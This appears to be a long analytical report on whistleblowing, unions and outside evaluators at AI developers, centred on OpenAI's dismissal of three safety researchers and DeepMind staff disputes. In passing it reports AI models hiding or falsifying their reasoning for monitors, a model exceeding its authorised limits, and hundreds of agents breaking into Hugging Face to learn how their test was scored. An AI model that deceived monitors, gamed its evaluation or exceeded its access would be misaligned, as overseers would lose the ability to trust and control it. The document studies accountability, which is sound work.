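The case could eventually show what executives did with the two employees' warning, since a court can order a company to hand over internal messages. But the state complains that its subpoenas (legal demands for evidence) have so far produced little beyond public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. So even an outside body with legal powers can spend months trying to find out what employees already know.

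### The dismissal of three safety researchers

The best-documented dispute is about three safety researchers at OpenAI, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. News that the company had parted with three people broke on 1 October 2026 (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*).

All three had worked on supervising AI models by reading the reasoning that many recent models write out before they answer, which can show signs that a model is planning to cheat or deceive. In 2025, before joining OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni led a paper that argued for preserving this record, with Wang among the co-authors. In 2026 they told colleagues they were worried about new designs that could make models more capable but hide more of the reasoning. No obvious law or company rule forbade such designs, so their concern was largely about lawful conduct.

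*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal investigation reprinted by Hindustan Times, gives the fullest account of what followed.

1. Over the summer, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid the more opaque designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal channel whose two dozen members included OpenAI's chief scientist.
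2. By August, Balesni and colleagues had written a similar proposal, which he says he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He also says that OpenAI authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt and that he removed company secrets first.
3. OpenAI let METR investigate the Hugging Face breach and named Korbak to the team working with it. METR hired Greenblatt to help read the logs. Korbak had complained internally that METR would get too little access. He communicated with Greenblatt through OpenAI's own message system and through Signal, an encrypted messaging app.
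4. On 1 September, the news site The Information published a story about the design of OpenAI's newest model, Astra. Within weeks, OpenAI opened an investigation into the leak.
5. Security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Some of the three had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to disappear.
6. A week later, OpenAI dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings.

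The three say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company, and that OpenAI never told them in writing what information they had mishandled. Greenblatt denies being the source of any leak to The Information. The table lists the reasons they say they heard, drawn from Hindustan Times, KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* and ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

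| | Reason the researcher reports hearing | Researcher's answer | OpenAI's public position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job | Nobody had approved the use of Signal, but this was not the only reason |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety groups | He had authorisation and took out sensitive details | The mishandling went beyond work with an outside evaluator |
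| Wang | She repeatedly opened an executive's email | She opened one message by mistake, reported it, and had asked months before to lose the access | The access itself was not the problem |

On 8 October the three fired researchers published a letter to OpenAI's board members and to its Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council. They wrote that their outside contacts took place "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite" (Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*). They asked OpenAI to fulfill its recent promise of outside safety auditors, keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring, and let its researchers continue talking to researchers elsewhere.

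OpenAI replied the next day that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* includes the full statement. In it, OpenAI also alleges a breach of trust beyond what the researchers' letter describes. The company said that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, that it agreed models should stay open to monitoring, and that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. It generally keeps employment matters private, and it gave no evidence for the alleged breach.

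The first two stages of resolving a concern worked in this case, since the researchers' worry reached the chief scientist and, by Balesni's account, a board member. The next two are harder to judge. OpenAI now publicly supports the researchers' aim, but *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI's own paper on Astra says the model is harder to monitor. At the fifth stage, the people who reported the concern came to harm, and the dispute is about why.

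Koch and his two co-authors, who help AI whistleblowers, point to the timing of the dismissals. In mid-September, Altman had called "employee-like access" for outside evaluators a great idea. OpenAI's president then signed a White House accord whose commitments included working with an external auditor or evaluator. Two days later, OpenAI dismissed the three employees. Koch and his co-authors argue that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly punished people for allegedly sharing it. But a company can consistently invite evaluators in and forbid staff to brief them on private phones. The argument is strong only if the approved way to brief evaluators was unclear or managers had tolerated the use of private phones.

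Critics also cite earlier dismissals. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, says the company dismissed him on a pretext in 2024 after he took security concerns to the board. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the blogger thezvi considers that claim credible.

In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed the head of its product policy team. The Wall Street Journal reported that she had opposed a plan to allow sexual conversations with ChatGPT. The company said that she had discriminated against a male colleague and that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. She called the allegation false.

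Several such disputes make it easier to believe that the stated reason for a dismissal was a pretext, but no one independent has published a finding on any of them. A large company will also dismiss some of its critics for ordinary reasons. Korbak had written publicly that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so. This suggests that OpenAI tolerated open criticism from at least one of the three for a while.

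### What an independent fact-finder would need to see

The two accounts are not complete opposites. The researchers may have broken a rule that OpenAI enforced only because they were troublesome, or because it suspected them of a leak they had nothing to do with. To separate these possibilities, a fact-finder would need five kinds of evidence:

1. The written rules on outside contacts as they stood in the summer, with any authorisation given to Balesni and Korbak.
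2. The documents and messages that reached Greenblatt and METR, including copies that survive on the recipients' side. Disappearing messages may have destroyed evidence that would clear the researchers as well as evidence against them.
3. The record of who opened the executive's email and when, along with Wang's request to have her access removed.
4. The investigation file and the messages among the people who decided on dismissal, for any mention of the researchers' safety work.
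5. OpenAI's treatment of other staff who did the same things.

The fifth item could be decisive, but only with the right comparison group. Suppose, for illustration, that 40 employees used disappearing messages with outside researchers and that ten of them were outspoken about safety. If OpenAI had picked three of the 40 without regard to their views, the chance that all three would be outspoken would be about 1 per cent. But OpenAI was looking for the source of a leak and suspected Greenblatt. If only 12 employees had been in touch with him and ten of those were outspoken, the chance would rise to about 55 per cent, and the pattern would be almost no evidence of motive.

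OpenAI's denial that it dismissed anyone for raising concerns does not rule out that it dismissed people for how they raised them, such as by discussing a proposal with an outside researcher. A fact-finder would have to decide whether such discussions were part of the job.

By late November 2026, no lawsuit, retaliation complaint or settlement by the three appeared to be public. In his letter of 29 October, Casar asked OpenAI what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissing them. He also asked whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. The deadline was 13 November, but 20 members of the minority party cannot compel an answer. Once Democrats control the House in January, its committees could issue subpoenas.

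California's suit against OpenAI might also produce relevant evidence. Pravda.ru, a weak source, reports in *California sues OpenAI over alleged loss of control* that the state accuses the company of discouraging employees from raising safety concerns. The main claims in the opening of the complaint are about safeguards, monitoring and misleading assurances, and they could succeed or fail regardless of the reason for the three dismissals.

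### Evidence of a chilling effect

Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outside groups and raise safety concerns. In their letter, the three wrote that abrupt dismissals like theirs "are chilling the open culture OpenAI has prized in the past" (NDTV's *OpenAI Denies Firing Researchers Over AI Safety Warnings*). This is second-hand evidence from people in a dispute with the company, and the colleagues who contacted them are probably not typical. The claim is still plausible, since the dismissals were public and staff could see that all three had worked on safety.

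The lack of a clear explanation may be doing more damage than the dismissals. If staff knew the offence was using disappearing messages, they could switch to an approved app and keep talking to evaluators, but if they don't know which act led to the dismissals, their safest course is to avoid evaluators altogether. OpenAI may have legal and ethical reasons not to discuss three people's conduct, as thezvi accepts, but it could publish the rule without discussing individuals.

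The dismissed researchers urged OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. The airline reporting programmes already have clear rules, with agreements that list the kinds of conduct that lose protection. Thezvi treats such clarity as an early test of OpenAI's sincerity, arguing that the company would have praised open dialogue whether or not it meant it.

People who are afraid to speak officially may still talk to reporters. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 24 November 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. If staff are avoiding evaluators but still talking to reporters anonymously, OpenAI may have made leaks more likely. Nobody has published a survey of OpenAI's staff from before and after the dismissals, which would show how many changed their behaviour.

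### Google DeepMind's non-disparagement clauses

A contract can have a similar effect without anyone losing a job. Spider's Web's *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* summarises, in Polish, a November 2026 Washington Post report on a dispute inside Google DeepMind. The Post had seen a British employee's contract with a non-disparagement clause that continued indefinitely after the job ended. Two current employees, who asked for anonymity because they feared consequences from the company, said such clauses made it harder to tell the public about the possible effects of AI. According to one employee, dozens of people had joined a discussion of the contracts on an internal platform, and some posted emoji alluding to George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

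The parties mostly agree on the facts. Google says it does not enforce such restrictions against former employees and no longer extends them beyond employment in contracts for new staff. Current staff want the same change in their existing contracts. Google also says it encourages open discussion of safety and has internal channels for concerns.

Their request is reasonable because a promise not to enforce a clause gives less protection than deleting it. A researcher who leaves in 2027 may want to criticise the company in 2032, when different executives may be in charge. The researcher would then have to pay a lawyer to find out whether the promise still holds. If Google does not use the clause, it should lose little by deleting it.

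In Britain the clause cannot block a protected disclosure, but an article arguing that the company releases models too quickly might not be protected. Spider's Web adds that employees can misjudge risks or disagree with a lawful business decision. That is a reason to check their claims, but it doesn't justify a lifelong ban on criticism, which applies to accurate critics as well as mistaken ones.

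### Releases that companies held back

Mills reports that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies can safely release their most powerful internal models. Some employees think researchers can work out how to control these models, while others want the companies to stop training new ones. Sources said some models had shown patterns of hiding their reasoning or writing a misleading version of it for human monitors, which is close to what the dismissed researchers had feared. Employees also said they feared executives would choose profit over safety.

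These fears do not show that the internal channels have failed, because staff appear to be arguing openly inside both companies about whether to release the models, which remain unreleased. An OpenAI spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that the company had delayed part of a recent model's training for more security work, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The sources are anonymous and not a random sample, so "many employees" could mean a majority or a vocal minority.

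Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits.

The reported reason for the decision is a test result, and the public does not know whether staff concerns played any part. An employee may have designed the test because of a worry, or argued against an executive who wanted to release the model anyway. The review may also have worked as planned, without anyone having to object. OpenAI was under unusual pressure at the time, with the Hugging Face breach still in the news and California's investigation under way, so the decision may not show how its internal review works without outside scrutiny.

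Most successful warnings leave even less of a public record. If an engineer persuades a team to repeat a test and postpone a launch by a week, the company has little reason to announce it. Doing so would reveal an unreleased model to competitors, show that the company nearly launched it with a flaw, and perhaps identify the engineer. The engineer also has no grievance to take to a journalist. A dismissal, by contrast, gives both sides a reason to defend themselves publicly.

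Public disputes therefore cannot show how often internal channels fail, and they can make the worse of two companies look better. Suppose staff at each of two developers raise 100 serious concerns in a year. The first developer fixes 90, and three of the ten people it turns down go public. The second fixes only 20, but its staff are so afraid that only one of the 80 people it turns down goes public. Newspaper readers would see three disputes at the first company and one at the second, although the second left eight times as many concerns unresolved.

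## Unions, staff groups and outside evaluators at AI developers

Staff who lose an argument inside an AI developer have begun to look for help that doesn't depend on a new law. Some have joined unions, and others have signed letters with staff at rival companies. Several developers have also promised to let outside evaluators examine their work. Unions, staff groups and evaluators could each act as an external backstop, depending on what information they can get, what they can compel developers to do and whom they can protect.

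### The union campaign at Google DeepMind

The union campaign at Google DeepMind's London office began in February 2025, when Google's parent company, Alphabet, dropped a promise not to use AI for purposes such as weapons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), summarising a WIRED report. Staff also tried internal routes, but one developer said in The National's *Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military* (2026) that management had ignored a couple of petitions, each with hundreds of signatures, and that questions at company meetings got "non-answers".

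In spring 2026, DeepMind employees in the Communication Workers Union voted by 98 per cent to seek recognition, which would oblige Google to bargain with the union. Only members voted, so the result is weak evidence of support across the office. If the union had 150 members in an office of 1,200, for example, 98 per cent of them would be about 12 per cent of the staff. A company spokesperson told Fortune (2026) in May that there had been no vote to unionise.

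Google refused voluntary recognition on 19 May but agreed to talks through Acas, a public mediation service, according to the Communication Workers Union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). The talks failed, and on 12 November the union and Unite, a larger union, applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, a tribunal that can declare a union recognised against the employer's wishes. A Communication Workers Union official said management had treated the talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google DeepMind said it had acted in good faith and listened to staff on both sides.

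Reports differ on how many people the unions would represent. Bot Mutiny gives roughly 1,000 staff in product-focused roles, while Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, gives 1,200 employees in London. The tribunal defines the group, called the bargaining unit, if the two sides can't agree on it. The Central Arbitration Committee's *Statutory Recognition*, a guide to the procedure, sets out what happens next:

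1. The committee checks, among other things, that at least 10 per cent of the proposed unit belong to the unions. It has ten working days to accept or reject the application, but can extend that.
2. If more than half of the unit are members, it may recognise the unions without a ballot.
3. Otherwise it can order a ballot, which the unions win with a majority of those voting.
4. If they lose, they cannot apply again for largely the same workers for three years.

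Until April 2026, the unions would also have needed votes in favour from 40 per cent of the whole unit. The Central Arbitration Committee's *New changes due to the Employment Rights Act 2025* (2026) announced the removal of this rule. If 500 of 1,200 staff voted, 251 votes in favour would now be enough, instead of 480. Steinhorn reported on 1 December that the vote had not yet taken place and that organisers hoped more than half of the office would take part.

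When an employer disputes a union's membership figures, an official compares the union's list with the employer's and reports only the totals, so the check would not show Google who had joined.

### Whether the union could win a right to refuse work

The campaigners want Google to stop supplying the Israeli and US militaries and restore its promise on weapons. They also want an independent ethics body and a right for individuals to refuse projects on moral grounds (Computer Weekly, *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*). Most of these demands concern lawful conduct, where other protections are weakest.

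A right to refuse would protect a researcher's conscience and job, but it might not stop the project, because a colleague may take over the task. The refusal affects the project only if the company can't find enough people willing to do the work. Norway's safety delegates, by contrast, can halt dangerous work for everyone.

Even if the unions win the ballot, the law will require Google to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays. Staff told Steinhorn that management already argues it need not bargain over its contracts and technologies, and the committee's guide supports that argument. Google could agree to bargain more widely, but the unions would have to persuade or pressure it.

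A strike is the obvious form of pressure, but British law protects strikes only in trade disputes, which must be wholly or mainly about matters such as terms of employment. In *BBC v Hearn* (1977), a broadcasting union had threatened to stop the BBC from transmitting a football final to apartheid South Africa. The Court of Appeal held that this was not a trade dispute. Lord Denning, one of the judges, suggested that it might have become one if the union had asked for a contract term letting its members refuse such work. A judge in the House of Lords later warned that a union can't turn an unrelated dispute into one about employment just by demanding a contract term.

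The DeepMind campaigners' demand for a right to refuse is therefore probably a safer legal basis for a strike than their demand that Google cancel its military contracts, because it concerns what the company can order its employees to do. A court could still decide that the real dispute was about the contracts.

### What American labour law protects

The US National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects most private-sector employees when they act together for "mutual aid or protection", even if they have no union. Lawyers call this concerted activity. Workers dismissed for it have six months to file a charge with the National Labor Relations Board, which can seek their reinstatement and back pay. In 1962, the Supreme Court held that the Act protected seven workers who had walked out of a bitterly cold machine shop.

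The Act protects people's interests as employees, so a warning about danger to the public may fall outside it. In 1953, the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of television technicians who had handed out leaflets attacking the quality of their station's programmes. The technicians were in a labour dispute with the station, but the leaflets did not mention it. In 2004, the board decided that the Act did not protect two nurses' call to a state hotline about excessive heat in a nursing home, because the nurses were concerned for the residents rather than about their own working conditions.

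The same distinction would apply to AI researchers. The Act probably protects several researchers who object that a launch schedule forces them to work through the night, but it may not protect them if their objection is that the schedule leaves too little time to test whether the model can help criminals attack hospitals. They could strengthen their position by asking for something that affects them as employees, such as a rule against punishing anyone for delaying a test.

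The Act excludes independent contractors and supervisors, and a senior researcher who directs a team could count as a supervisor. It usually does not protect an employee who complains without acting for colleagues or trying to involve them. It also does not normally protect people who refuse some tasks while drawing full pay for the rest. Researchers in California who wanted the right that DeepMind's staff are demanding would generally have to win it in a contract.

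### How much power scarce researchers have

People who know how to train Gemini, Google's main AI model, are harder to replace than garment workers in Dhaka. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind has had no layoffs in years and worries about people leaving, and the employees she interviewed think this gives them unusual bargaining power. In the models of exit discussed earlier, an employer listens most to the people it needs and could lose.

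In 2018, Google gave up a Pentagon contract after a staff petition, as Clubic's *Comment les chercheurs de Google se battent pour révéler au monde* recalls. But it has since lifted its restrictions on military AI and signed an agreement that lets the Pentagon use its models for any lawful government purpose. Management was able to reverse what the petition had won. A collective agreement would be harder for management to drop on its own, though in Britain such agreements are not usually enforceable in court.

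Bargaining power also depends on how many people act. Suppose a contract earns $100 million a year, and replacing each researcher who leaves over it costs $2 million. If ten leave, the company loses $20 million and still gains by keeping the contract. If 60 leave, only 5 per cent of a 1,200-person office, it loses $120 million and would have done better to cancel the contract. Nobody outside Google knows the real figures, but the calculation shows why one indispensable researcher may get a pay rise and still fail to change a policy.

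The "research strike" that DeepMind staff have discussed would affect Google more slowly than a strike on an assembly line, which stops production the same day. Staff would hold back work expected to improve products such as Gemini, but customers could go on using the current version. The delay could still be expensive in a close race with other developers, although Google employs researchers in other countries and could move some of the work there.

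Workers with scarce skills do not always want a union, either. Rockstar, the maker of the *Grand Theft Auto* games, balloted more than 1,500 British staff in November 2026. Voting opened days before the company's biggest launch, when Rockstar presumably needed its staff badly. The staff rejected union recognition by 75.3 to 24.7 per cent on a turnout of 93.2 per cent, according to LBC's *GTA developer Rockstar’s UK staff vote against union recognition deal*. Most may have been satisfied with their jobs, or confident that they could negotiate for themselves. Rockstar's staff were not voting on military contracts, so DeepMind's staff could easily vote differently.

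Scarce skills don't reliably protect individuals either. OpenAI dismissed three specialists in monitoring AI reasoning on the same day, whatever its reasons. The Rockstar ballot took place while a tribunal was hearing claims from 23 former staff that the company dismissed them in October 2025 for union activity. Senior company figures say the reason was disparaging comments on a chat server. A union can pay for lawyers and keep such a case going, but the tribunal was still hearing evidence more than a year after the dismissals.

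The researchers' advantage may also shrink. DeepMind employees told Steinhorn that they want to organise before companies can claim that AI has made researchers replaceable.

### Letters and resignations

Staff groups can form much faster than a union can win recognition, and they can include employees from several companies. In March 2026, nearly 1,000 Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to Clubic. The following month, Google announced its classified agreement with the Pentagon, although more than 600 employees opposed it.

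In the "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic called for developers to slow down together, which no single employer could deliver. A company that slows down alone may lose customers and staff to its rivals, and its executives can use that as a reason to continue. Staff at several companies can partly answer this objection by addressing all their employers at once. Large numbers of signatories also make it harder to punish any one person, as in the earlier example of workers who report as a group.

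Leaders of the signatories' companies disagreed about whether to slow down. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for developers to pace their work, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed with him. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need to slow down, according to a September report by ETV Bharat. The letter may have influenced Amodei and Altman, but OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in the same month that staff published the letter, which gave executives a separate reason to change their minds.

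A standing group such as the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff could do more than a single letter, for example by checking a year later whether companies have kept their promises. But it would need members who can see what is happening inside the companies. Employers also do not have to bargain with a staff group unless it has won recognition as a union. If members share confidential test results to support their case, they may lose whatever legal protection they have.

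Other employees resign, as Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, did in September 2026, warning that AI could kill everyone. NDTV reported that he left before his equity in the company had vested. Giving up that money suggests he believes his warning, though it doesn't make the warning more likely to be true. In Hirschman's terms, he chose exit over further attempts to change Anthropic from inside, so he can no longer question its test plans or notice new problems there.

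Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who worked on electricity grids, stayed and organised for a year before leaving. HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza* describes how she helped organise a protest outside the office in February 2026. In April, after the Pentagon agreement, she stopped working, using sick leave and holiday. She resigned in October after concluding that petitions were not enough and that staff should have gone on strike.

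Her departure did not end the military contracts, and Google could presumably replace someone whose work did not involve them. But she also published the lifelong non-disparagement clause in her contract, and Steinhorn reports that the company is now looking at amending existing contracts.

### What METR could see after the Hugging Face breach

Unions and staff groups know mainly what their members know. An outside evaluator may see more, because the company can give it access to internal records. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI let METR investigate what OpenAI's agents had done. METR reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently to learn how their test was scored.

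METR could reach such findings only by studying OpenAI's records, so the investigation depended on access at least as much as on skill. Suppose agents escaped in ten of a company's 100 test runs. An evaluator who examines 20 runs chosen at random has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing at least one escape. If the company picks the 20 runs, it can leave out all ten escapes, and even the best analysts would find none. METR knew which incident to ask about, partly because the agents had broken into another company's systems. An outsider would find it much harder to ask about an escape that stayed within the developer's own network.

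Tomek Korbak, one of the three researchers OpenAI later dismissed, had complained internally that METR would get too little access. Whatever the reason for his dismissal, METR had no power to protect him. Evaluators often need employees to tell them which records exist, so they may learn less at the next company if its staff are afraid to talk.

METR described its work as a brief investigation of the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. Logs of the agents can show how the attack unfolded. To find out why executives reportedly turned down two employees' request for better monitoring months earlier, an investigator would also need the executives' messages and the right to question them.

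### Evaluators inside the company

In his September essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators would work alongside staff instead of receiving a finished model shortly before its release. This could solve part of the access problem, because someone who attends meetings may hear about a skipped test while there is still time to run it. In October, OpenAI said it was still finalising contracts with outside assessors.

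On 29 September, President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on advanced AI. It commits the companies to internal controls, a board committee and an external auditor or evaluator. The accord is voluntary, so a company that appoints a weak auditor, or none, breaks a public promise without breaking the law.

Auditing an AI developer can be compared with auditing a company's accounts. The auditor of a publicly traded American company checks its accounts against published standards. A committee of independent directors hires the auditor, and a separate body inspects the auditor's work. If the auditor finds serious illegal conduct and the board does nothing, the law can require a report to the SEC. Without comparable standards and duties, two AI auditors could examine the same company, reach opposite conclusions and both claim to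 have done their job.

Nuclear inspectors are a closer model for embedded evaluators. The NRC has posted resident inspectors at American nuclear plants since the late 1970s, and its rules give them the same access as regular plant employees. That resembles the "employee-like access" Altman praised, but a nuclear plant's owner must grant it.

| | Evaluator under contract | NRC resident inspector |
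|---|---|---|
| Right of entry | Whatever the contract allows, for as long as it lasts | Access equal to an employee's, under federal rules |
| Publication | May need the company's approval | The NRC normally publishes inspection reports, without security details |
| Funding | Donations or fees from the company | The NRC's budget, mostly from fees that the law makes the industry pay |
| Power to order a fix | None, unless the company agrees to it in advance | The inspector reports to the NRC, which can order changes or a shutdown |
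| Protection for staff who talk to it | Depends on the contract and on general law | Federal law forbids retaliation against workers who take safety concerns to the NRC |

An inspector can be independent even if the company it inspects pays for the work, as in the nuclear industry, which pays for most of its own regulation. It matters more whether the company can choose the inspector, set the fee or stop paying after a bad report. METR has said that it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, which removes one source of pressure, but it still needs their permission to see unreleased models. It may also need their approval to publish. When METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report because it drew on confidential information.

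Since California's AI law doesn't protect reports to outside researchers, an employee who tells an embedded evaluator about a skipped test may have to rely on the company's permission to talk. The evaluator's contract with the company could let any employee speak to the evaluator without a manager's approval, and treat retaliation for doing so as a breach. It could also let the evaluator publish its main findings without the company's consent, after removing security details, and bar the company from ending the arrangement early because of what it found.

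Access still doesn't guarantee action. The NRC had resident inspectors at Millstone too, yet it was slow to act on George Galatis's concerns. An embedded evaluator who finds a similar problem at an AI developer can tell the company and perhaps the public, but in California only the company or a court could currently stop the release.
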